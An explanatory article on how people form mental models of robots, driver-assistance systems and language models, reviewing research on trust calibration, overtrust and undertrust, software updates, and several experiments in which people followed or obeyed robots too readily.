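# Helping people understand AI and robots so that they can be deployed more safely

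## Mental models, trust and how wrong beliefs cause accidents

Robots, driver-assistance systems and AI advisers take over part of a task that a person used to do alone, and they do it imperfectly. The user has to decide when to let the machine work, when to watch it and when to step in. Users base these decisions on what they believe the machine can do, so a wrong belief can turn an ordinary fault into an accident. Researchers study this problem in human factors, the field that fits equipment to the people who operate it. Its early cases came from aircraft, ships and factories, and researchers now apply the same ideas to household robots, partly automated cars and chatbots.

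*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work in the field builds on, describes an early case, the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. If the crew had doubted the system, they would have had a day to check the ship's position by other means. The review also describes the opposite mistake, in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the equipment could have provided.

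### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a machine can do, when it fails and what it will do next. The term comes from cognitive psychology. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an internal representation of a system that people build through interaction, starting from what they already know and expect. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, a good mental model lets a person interpret and predict the system's operation and recognise its limits. Recognising the limits matters most for safety, because a user with only a vague idea of how a machine normally works can still avoid harm if they know when conditions are not normal.

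Someone who approaches a humanoid robot from the side may assume that it can see them, because a person in its place could. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) gives this as an example of a misaligned mental model, in which people assume that the robot's field of view matches a human's when it may be narrower.

Sanchez and colleagues give an example from software. Programmers often keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files that should stay out of a project's shared history. A user may believe that a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits software for the user, cannot read the files on that list. If the belief is wrong, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. In both examples, the machine works as its makers built it, and the danger comes from the person's mistaken belief about it.

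### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when the outcome is uncertain, though definitions differ in detail. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In research on organisations, the most widely used definition is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See quote from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Neither definition includes reliance, which is what the person then does, such as following a machine's advice or leaving it unwatched.

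Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

It is less settled how much trust depends on understanding. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), who studied automation on the UK railways, describe an account in which people need an accurate mental model before they can trust a system. For Lee and See, trust matters most when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely, because trust then guides how much people rely on it. Most users understand part of a machine and rely on trust for the rest, so the less they understand, the more room there is for error.

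Trustworthiness is how far a machine deserves trust for a given task and setting. A robot lawnmower may deserve trust on a fenced lawn but not on one where small children play. Trustworthiness depends on the machine and its surroundings, while trust is held by the person, so either can change without the other. For example, a friendlier face may raise people's trust in a robot without making it more reliable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. Transparency means making a machine's goals, state, reasons or limits available to the people it affects, and designers use it to bring trust and trustworthiness closer together.

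For robots that share space with people, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, divide trustworthiness into three properties:

- **Safety:** physical risk stays within bounds that suit the task and the person.
- **Behavioural intelligibility:** people can anticipate what the robot will do. This covers predictability, how well its motion matches what an observer who knows its goal expects, and legibility, how quickly and clearly the motion reveals that goal.
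- **Perceptual alignment:** people form accurate beliefs about the robot's abilities, limits and role.

Engineers can change these properties through the robot's body, its sensing and control, and the signals it gives. The framework's main point is that a change meant to improve one property can worsen another. A soft arm may hit with less force, but its motion is harder to control. People also tend to assume that a soft robot is gentle, although it can still hurt someone when it moves fast.

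Pagliarani and colleagues work through an example in which a hospital robot hands a cup of water to an elderly patient. They express one part of safety as a margin, 1 − F/F<sub>max</sub>, where F is the contact force and F<sub>max</sub> is the maximum force allowed for that patient. If the limit were 50 newtons and the arm pressed with 40, the margin would be 0.2; a negative margin would mean that the robot had exceeded the limit. For intelligibility, the patient has to recognise where and when the handover will happen. For perceptual alignment, evaluators compare the force the patient expected with the measured force, and a patient who overestimates the danger can ask for a demonstration. Pagliarani and colleagues present the framework as a proposal and leave its validation to later studies.

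The hospital example also includes visitors, who are bystanders, meaning people affected by a machine they did not choose to use. Unlike users, bystanders usually can't read instructions, practise or switch the machine off. Yet a visitor in the corridor or a pedestrian at a crossing has to judge within seconds whether the machine has detected them and what it will do. Bystanders can be harmed by the user's wrong beliefs as well as their own.

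### Three tests of trust

Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. A car's satellite navigation device can illustrate all of them.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Suppose a navigation device gives good directions but usually predicts arrival twenty minutes too early. A driver who plans a tight train connection around its predictions overtrusts the device, while one who ignores its directions and gets lost undertrusts it.

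Resolution is how sensitive a person's trust is to differences in a system's capability. If the driver buys a new device that makes a fifth as many mistakes, but they still double-check every route, their trust hasn't changed even though the device is much more capable. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user with poor resolution who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds in 60% or 90% of its attempts to grasp an object.

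Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right time. A driver whose navigation device finds good routes may assume that its speed limits are just as dependable, even though the maker has not updated them for years. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity. Trust has low temporal specificity when it stays the same while the machine's capability changes from moment to moment, as when the driver relies on the position marker in a long tunnel that the satellite signal does not reach.

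Someone may correctly judge a machine's average performance and still be badly wrong about how well it does each of its jobs.

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See connect miscalibrated trust to misuse and disuse, two kinds of behaviour that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Overtrust may lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but trust is a state of mind and doesn't always determine what people do. A person can overtrust a machine they never use, and an overworked employee may rely on one they distrust.

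False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute them to designers often setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects it every time but also sounds on 1% of the other days. The alarm will give about ten false warnings for each true one. An operator who learns to ignore it has judged its record fairly accurately, but will probably ignore the true warning too. Undertrust of this kind is a safety risk as well as a waste of equipment.

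Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without properly considering the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. This abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an accident that seems to start with a user's wrong belief may have started earlier, in the design.

### From belief to harm

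A wrong belief about a machine causes harm by raising a person's trust in it, which makes them more likely to rely on it. They look away, follow its advice or stand too close, and they or someone else is harmed if the machine fails and nobody stops the failure in time.

The chain can break at any of these steps. Lee and See note that operators who trust automation and intend to use it may lack the time to engage it, or may find it isn't worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. These influences can stop people from acting on accurate beliefs as easily as on wrong ones. For example, a nurse who knows that a monitor misreads one patient in ten may have too many patients to check its readings. An unwatched machine may also not fail that day, or it may fail harmlessly because its arm is padded or a sensor stops it.

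In a hypothetical example, a robot does 500 jobs of type A and 500 of type B. It succeeds in 95% of the type A jobs and 60% of the type B jobs, so it fails 25 times on A and 200 times on B. A user who believes that it succeeds in 95% of both sees no reason to watch either, and all 225 failures go uncaught. A user with the right beliefs watches every type B job. If that user catches 80% of the type B failures, 40 go uncaught, as do the 25 on A, for a total of 65. If they catch only 20%, 160 type B failures go uncaught and the total is 185.

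| What the user believes | What the user watches | Share of failures caught while watching | Failures that go uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% success on both types | Nothing | None | 225 |
| 77.5% success on both types | Half the jobs of each type | 80% | 135 |
| 95% on A, 60% on B | All jobs of type B | 80% | 65 |
| 95% on A, 60% on B | All jobs of type B | 20% | 185 |

The second row shows the effect of poor specificity. The robot's average success rate over all the jobs is 77.5%, so this user is right on average. But the average gives the user no reason to watch one type of job more than the other, so they spread the same 500 checks evenly and miss about twice as many failures as the user who knows where failures occur.

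More accurate beliefs reduce harm only if they change what people do and the new behaviour works. A user who watches only type B jobs leaves 25 + 200 × (1 − w × c) failures uncaught, where w is the share of type B jobs they watch and c is the share of failures they catch while watching. If either w or c is zero, all 225 failures go uncaught. This happens when someone learns the true success rates but is too busy to watch, or watches every job but cannot see a failure coming or cannot react to it.

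Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad. If failing at A meant dropping a heavy crate and failing at B meant putting a label on crooked, the user would do better to watch A, even though it has the higher success rate. To use the machine safely, people therefore need a mental model that includes what happens when it fails as well as how often it fails.

### Measuring understanding, trust and reliance

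Sanchez and colleagues list many ways to find out what people believe about a machine: interviews and open questions, thinking aloud, "teach-back" (in which participants explain the system to someone else), comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting. Each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, so results are difficult to compare across studies. Interviews capture what people can put into words. In a prediction test, participants say what the machine will do in a given situation, and researchers check the answer against what it does. This is closer to what a driver or a robot's co-worker needs to get right.

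Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) set out to help others interpret scores from one with nine items, which cover competence, benevolence, risk, and legal or other protections. They argue that the highest score should not be the goal, because a respondent who agrees with "I trust it completely" may be overtrusting. Their participants, 711 in one study and 227 in another, had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or for payments. A score from such a survey can suggest overtrust but cannot confirm it, because the survey does not measure how well the system performs.

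Calibration requires both sides of the comparison. The simplest form is a signed gap:

gap = performance the person believes in − performance measured in tests

In the robot example, the user who expects 95% success on both types has a gap of zero on A and +35 percentage points on B. A positive gap means the user overestimates the robot, and a negative gap means the user underestimates it. Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring such gaps for a robot's success rate, its sensing range and the contact it can tolerate. They want over- and underestimates reported separately because the two have different consequences and remedies. Over- and underestimates can also cancel out in an average. The user who expects 77.5% success on both types has gaps of −17.5 points on A and +17.5 on B, which average to zero.

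Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, tried to compute such a gap while people used a chatbot for hiring, legal and financial tasks. Their software subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust and reports overtrust or undertrust when the difference passes a threshold. The result depends on the accuracy of both estimates. In their prototype, the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark, with no evidence about the specific task, and was then adjusted using a human observer's judgements. Such an estimate can therefore contain the same error that users make when they judge how well a system will do a particular task from their overall impression of it.

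People may not distinguish between their trust in an AI's prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and asked them to rate all three for each one. The ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between .87 and .93. The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but its statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable estimates, so it does not rule out learning.

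*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied how 17 US military aviators used optional automation while they performed four simulated flying tasks at once. It recorded how long each aviator kept the automation on and how often they turned it on, both unprompted and when prompted. The type of task and the workload predicted this behaviour, but questionnaires on general willingness to trust technology and on trust in this particular automation did not predict any of it. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a moderate link, but a wider review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), similarly found that the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, greater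 reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

Trust ratings and behaviour are sometimes more closely linked. In the experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who rated a decision aid as more trustworthy also followed its advice more often, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups. How closely ratings and behaviour agree seems to depend on the task, and partly on the measures. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that many questionnaires mix questions about attitude with questions about intention, and that the same act of reliance can come from different states of mind. One person leaves a machine alone because they trust it and another because they are busy. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) treats delegation as a stronger sign of trust than passive reliance, because handing over a task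 that one could do oneself is a choice, while failing to intervene may not be.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that much research on AI advice does not separate trust from behaviour. They write that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a user accepts the AI's predictions. If the same count measures both, a study cannot show that better-calibrated trust led to better reliance. In the robot example, a user who watched type B only because a supervisor ordered it would be counted as having well-calibrated trust.

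Benk and Sokol also doubt that calibration makes sense for every decision, because it presupposes a right answer against which to judge the machine. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool for the shorter of two paths, gets a correct answer, and is then injured in a storm on a path without shelter. The hiker was right to trust the tool's answer but needed help with a different question. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined. Much of what robots and driver-assistance systems do fits that description, since observers can usually agree on whether a gripper dropped a cup or a car left its lane. The objection applies more strongly to AI advice on open-ended personal, legal or medical questions.

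A more practical answer to the problem of the shared measure is to collect evidence of people's beliefs and behaviour separately. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend asking people to estimate a robot's limits and, in the same sessions, recording how often they intervene, avoid it unnecessarily or pull away from it. A study that also counted the failures people didn't catch could trace how beliefs lead to harm.

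## How people form beliefs about what a machine can do

People start to form a mental model of a machine before they use it, often without noticing. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* that watching a robot is enough to start forming one. At first, people base this model mostly on the machine's looks and voice and on what they have seen in films and advertisements. Later experience corrects some of these early beliefs but not others.

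### Appearance, fiction and demonstration videos

*Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* argues that a robot's appearance leads people to expect certain abilities and a certain level of intelligence. Brooks, a roboticist, co-invented the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner shaped like a flat disk. People who see one don't expect it to climb stairs or wash windows, and it can't. Its handle correctly suggests that a person can pick it up. The Packbot, a military robot from the same company, runs on tracks like a small tank, so people expect it to cross rough ground. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, operators drove Packbots up staircases covered in rubble.

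Brooks is mainly concerned about sales, because customers who expected more from a robot than it could do will not buy another. Expecting too much can also be dangerous, for example when someone assumes that a humanoid robot has as wide a field of view as a person.

Pagliarani and colleagues describe these judgements as quick and largely automatic. They cite two decades of research reviews in which people's trust in robots depends increasingly on form and personality, and less on measured performance. They attribute this partly to fiction, from which audiences have learned to associate large eyes and soft features with kindness, and an armoured human shape with competence. In one study they cite, exposure to fictional robots raised people's expectations of real ones. *Three Laws of Robot Design*, a post from the robot company Robust.AI, similarly observes from practice that people compare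 robots with science-fiction characters, so many expect a robot to do almost anything a person can.

Demonstration videos also raise people's expectations of robots. Brooks warns that a video doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed or whether it could repeat the task elsewhere. Some videos play at many times real speed, and in some a person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation).

A well-known case is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores that the company 1X opened for pre-order in October 2025. When the Wall Street Journal tested it, a remote operator controlled the robot during every task (DroneXL, 2025). According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO could open a door by itself but probably couldn't do a chore that took longer than about 30 seconds. Owners could schedule sessions in which a 1X employee would take over. 1X had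 not hidden its use of remote operators. Its launch video labelled the two scenes in which NEO acted alone, but viewers had to notice the labels and infer that NEO was not acting alone in the other scenes.

A year later, labelling was still inconsistent. On 28 October 2026, the website Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one carried partial labels. Five gave no indication either way, and the site could not check the tenth. The sample is small, and a label records only the maker's claim. A missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot, because some humanoids now do long tasks on their own. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tidied a kitchen it had never seen, with a general-purpose AI model choosing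 its actions.

Remote control also has a legitimate use in development. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) profiles a worker who may spend eight hours a day producing training data by steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. The footage looks much the same whether a person or a program is in control. Even when a video is truthfully labeled "autonomous", one success doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. Token Runner quotes Figure's own result that its newest model succeeded in 56% of attempts across 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% without a new form of training.

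### Learning by analogy and by contrast

Once people meet the machine, they have to make sense of what it does. Booth and colleagues used two theories of how people learn concepts to review 35 papers on teaching between humans and robots. MIT AeroAstro's *How to help humans understand robots* summarises the work.

According to analogical transfer theory, people who meet something new look for something familiar and apply what they know about it. Someone who sees a robot arm shaped like a human arm will compare it to a human arm. The comparison helps them predict features the two share, such as the ability to reach forward and grip, but misleads them where the two differ. If the robot's elbow bends in a direction no human elbow can, a co-worker may stand in a spot that would be safe beside a person. Because people will make comparisons anyway, Booth and colleagues recommend guiding them towards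 suitable ones.

Variation theory concerns the examples a person sees. It holds that people notice a feature of something when that feature changes while others stay the same. In the MIT account, learning goes through repetition, contrast, generalisation and variation. Suppose a new owner wants to know which objects a kitchen robot can pick up:

- **Repetition:** the robot picks up the same blue mug several times, so the owner learns what success looks like.
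- **Contrast:** it tries a clear drinking glass and misses, which suggests that transparency matters.
- **Generalisation:** it picks up red and white mugs from different shelves, so colour and shelf do not seem to matter.
- **Variation:** object, lighting and position all change together, and the owner tests the whole idea.

Without the drinking glass example, the owner could watch the robot succeed a hundred times and still not know where its ability ends. Booth therefore argues that people need negative examples, which researchers rarely show because displaying a robot's mistakes seems counterintuitive. In a workshop paper, Booth, Shah and colleagues add that seeing a robot only succeed, or only fail, biases people's judgement of its competence. Promotional videos usually show repeated successes and leave out the failures.

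The recommendations rest on evidence from other fields. The 2022 paper reviewed earlier studies, and Booth planned to rebuild some of those studies' experiments to see whether the theories improved learning about robots. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) reports that both theories have extensive support in many domains, but no support yet as accounts of how people form mental models of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

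### Generalising from one answer to another

Language models make it harder to judge what a machine can do because they have no visible shape to suggest their limits, and people can ask them almost anything. Brooks claims in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that when people see an AI system perform one task, they immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and that their estimate is usually far too high.

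In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people estimate what a language model can do. Participants in an online survey judged how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

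For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find the pairs that would change it. BERT separated test pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, so people's generalisations follow a pattern beyond that. For instance, BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would lower expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers also had more effect, with a predicted 46% chance of changing a belief, compared with 32% for right answers.

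These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who sees that the first model can only do arithmetic gives it just those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. A user who concludes that the second is good at all mathematics gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers.

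The researchers tested eight real models for this problem by comparing them with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. If a person thinks a model has probability b of answering correctly, a correct answer earns b points and a wrong one earns α(1 − b), where α is the weight on wrong answers. Each model's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. Setting α = 99 represents a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. The table gives the scores for three of the models, from weakest to strongest.

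| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The only thing about a model that affected the predicted expectations was whether its first answer was right. A stronger model gets more first answers right, so people more often expect it to answer later questions correctly, including some it gets wrong.

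The table does show the reversal, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions the model failed. For those questions, they would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. With 500 sampled question pairs, a gap that size could be partly chance. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, so a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at predicting the strongest model's failures than the weakest model's, which is worrying if they use the strongest model for more important work. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, and users have had more practice.

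### Why the generalisations go wrong

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people judge what an AI can do by how hard tasks are for humans. When a person fails an easy sum, we reasonably doubt that they can do a hard one, but an AI may fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard.

One study used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT's success on them had no correlation with how hard people found them, but participants still expected it to do worse on the ones people find hard. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32) as for another human (−0.65). Participants lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

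In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Even after dozens of rounds of feedback, 34% of participants were choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when it appeared as a neutral "black box". Choosing the AI for everything would yield about 13.2 correct answers over ten problems of each type, modestly fewer than the 14.4 from the best policy.

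People may project their own choices, as well as their own abilities, onto AI. In the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted those of a generative AI system.

People also tend to merge an AI's separate abilities into one impression. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this tendency by having 240 US adults use what appeared to be one AI assistant for three tasks in varying order. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In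 each of ten rounds per task, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

For every 10 points higher a participant's belief was at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture task expecting 85% accuracy would therefore start travel planning with an expectation about 15 points higher than someone who had just finished the grammar task expecting 35%. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as an error, which is too strict for real systems, because an assistant that is good at one language task is often good at another. In this experiment, though, success at one task gave no useful information about the next, but people still relied on it. Their beliefs also affected their behaviour, since participants who expected the AI to be right were more likely to let it answer.

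Participants with higher AI literacy scores began with slightly higher expectations rather than more caution, even after the researchers accounted for their general willingness to trust automation.

### Long use and software updates

Direct experience partly replaces these first impressions over time. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes.

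Even an ideal learner may take a long time to discover a rare fault. If a robot drops one cup in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that its owner will see no drops in the first hundred handovers (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The owner will probably trust the robot more after each successful handover and watch it less closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case to study is a person who overtrusts a robot after many routine handovers. The robot's hardware may be wearing out while its owner's confidence is still growing. Most studies miss this because participants rate a robot only once, after a brief encounter.

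A software update can also make an accurate belief about a machine wrong. In an experiment by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019), participants learned by practice when to accept an AI adviser's recommendations, and the researchers then replaced the adviser with a more accurate version. The human and AI together could then do worse than before if the new version made mistakes in cases where the old one had been reliable.

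Suppose an AI adviser gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and gets them right alone. Together they make no mistakes. An update then fixes 15 of the 20 old errors but introduces 10 new ones among the 80 cases the user no longer checks, so the adviser now gets 85 right. If the user carries on as before, the pair makes 10 mistakes. Bansal and colleagues defined an update's compatibility as the extent to which the new version stays right where the old one was right, and they proposed training new versions with a penalty for new errors.

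Later work gives reasons to expect the problem to persist, though little of it has followed people through real updates. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a robot whose learned skills improve while its user still believes what they saw during onboarding, the structured first sessions in which people learn a system's limits. Slow learning makes this worse. For example, someone might begin with no strong view of a robot, equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, and then watch 100 successful handovers. By Bayes' rule, they should now expect a success rate of 101/102, or 99%. An update then causes the robot to fail one time in five. After ten more handovers with two failures, their expectation should fall only to 109/112, or 97%, because the calculation still includes the old version's record. A slower learner who moved half as far would expect 98%, when the true rate is 80%. Both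 would do better to start a new count after the update, but they can only do so if they know that something relevant has changed.

### How low expectations sustain themselves

People who expect too much of a machine tend to use it and may see it fail, sometimes with serious consequences, but people who expect too little may never learn that they are wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues describe this second case as a self-reinforcing failure, in which low expectations discourage people from interacting with the machine, so they don't discover its abilities and keep their inaccurate belief. Their example is a capable robot arm that limits its own force but shows no sign of doing so. People avoid it because they think it might hurt them.

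A single odd mistake may be enough to lower people's beliefs about what a machine can do. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot for parents that gives mostly useful answers but sometimes misunderstands the question. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The others saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as a comparison of baby food brands. Belief in Dewey's performance fell by 80% more in the second group. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of the second group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the first. Only 1.3% of the second group went on to use it, compared with 3.3% of the first. These usage figures are weak evidence by themselves because they represent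 roughly 6 and 15 people, but they are consistent with the parents' stated beliefs and choice of link.

The parents who left had no further chance to learn that most of Dewey's answers were good. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer in every round, even when they chose to answer themselves. Outside a laboratory, people who don't ask get no answer to check. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time and every owner gives up if the first attempt fails, one in ten owners will stop using it for good. They will have seen it only fail, and will have no further experience with it to correct that impression.

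## Experiments in which people trusted robots too much

In three experiments published between 2015 and 2017, many people relied on a robot they had good reason to doubt. They followed a robot that had just lost its way, obeyed one that was visibly faulty, or opened a locked door for one they knew nothing about. Researchers often cite these experiments as evidence of overtrust, although the experiments mainly recorded what participants did and show less clearly what they believed about the robot.

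### A staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and four colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it make mistakes. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led each participant to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Wagner, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that 13 people saw the robot take an efficient route and 13 saw it take a roundabout one.

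Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers filled a hallway with artificial smoke, setting off an alarm, while each participant was in a room with the door closed. The participant opened the door and saw a robot lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different doorway, the one the participant had used to come in. All 26 participants followed the robot.

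The team then tried other kinds of failure with 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. For six, it made its mistake during the emergency, by pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette reported in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. The first 26 had all followed it, so 11 of the later 16 must have done so too. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

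Such a one-sided result is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a group of only 13 people. If only three in four people would follow a robot that had just lost its way, all 13 would do so about 2% of the time. The groups of five and six people are too small for a similar estimate. Most participants were also college students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

### A faulty robot in the home

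*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and the friend's robot met them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out their selections incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

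The robot then made four odd requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy than the working one, but were about as willing to do what it asked.

The University of Hertfordshire announced in a press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, that the vast majority of people will blindly follow a robot's requests. This is an exaggeration, at least for the request to pour the orange juice. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues write in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that 27 of 40 participants poured it, so about a third did not.

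The comparison between the working and faulty robots is also weaker than it looks. If the 40 participants split evenly, each group had 20 people. An experiment of that size would miss a real fall in obedience from 80% to 55% more than half the time. The robot's faults may therefore have had an effect that the study was too small to detect.

When the researchers asked participants to explain their actions, 26 said in some form that they were just following instructions, which Salem and colleagues call "autopilot mode". Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or said they would not normally act this way, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. One participant mistakenly expected a robot always to give the right answer, but most of the other explanations were about the situation.

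### A robot at a dormitory door

Unlike the volunteers in both of these experiments, the people tested in *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) did not know they were taking part in research. The researchers placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in or out. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and the researchers asked for consent only afterwards. The doors had signs against letting strangers follow residents in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email warning about thieves who did this.

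In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub. The table shows how many people or groups helped it in each of the 72 trials.

| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, undisguised | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, undisguised | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a food courier | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

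Individuals were much more likely to let the robot in when it was disguised, and groups were much more likely than individuals to let it in undisguised. Both differences were statistically significant. Booth and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, because only letting it in is a security risk. Individuals did let it out about twice as often as they let it in, but with so few trials the difference could have been chance.

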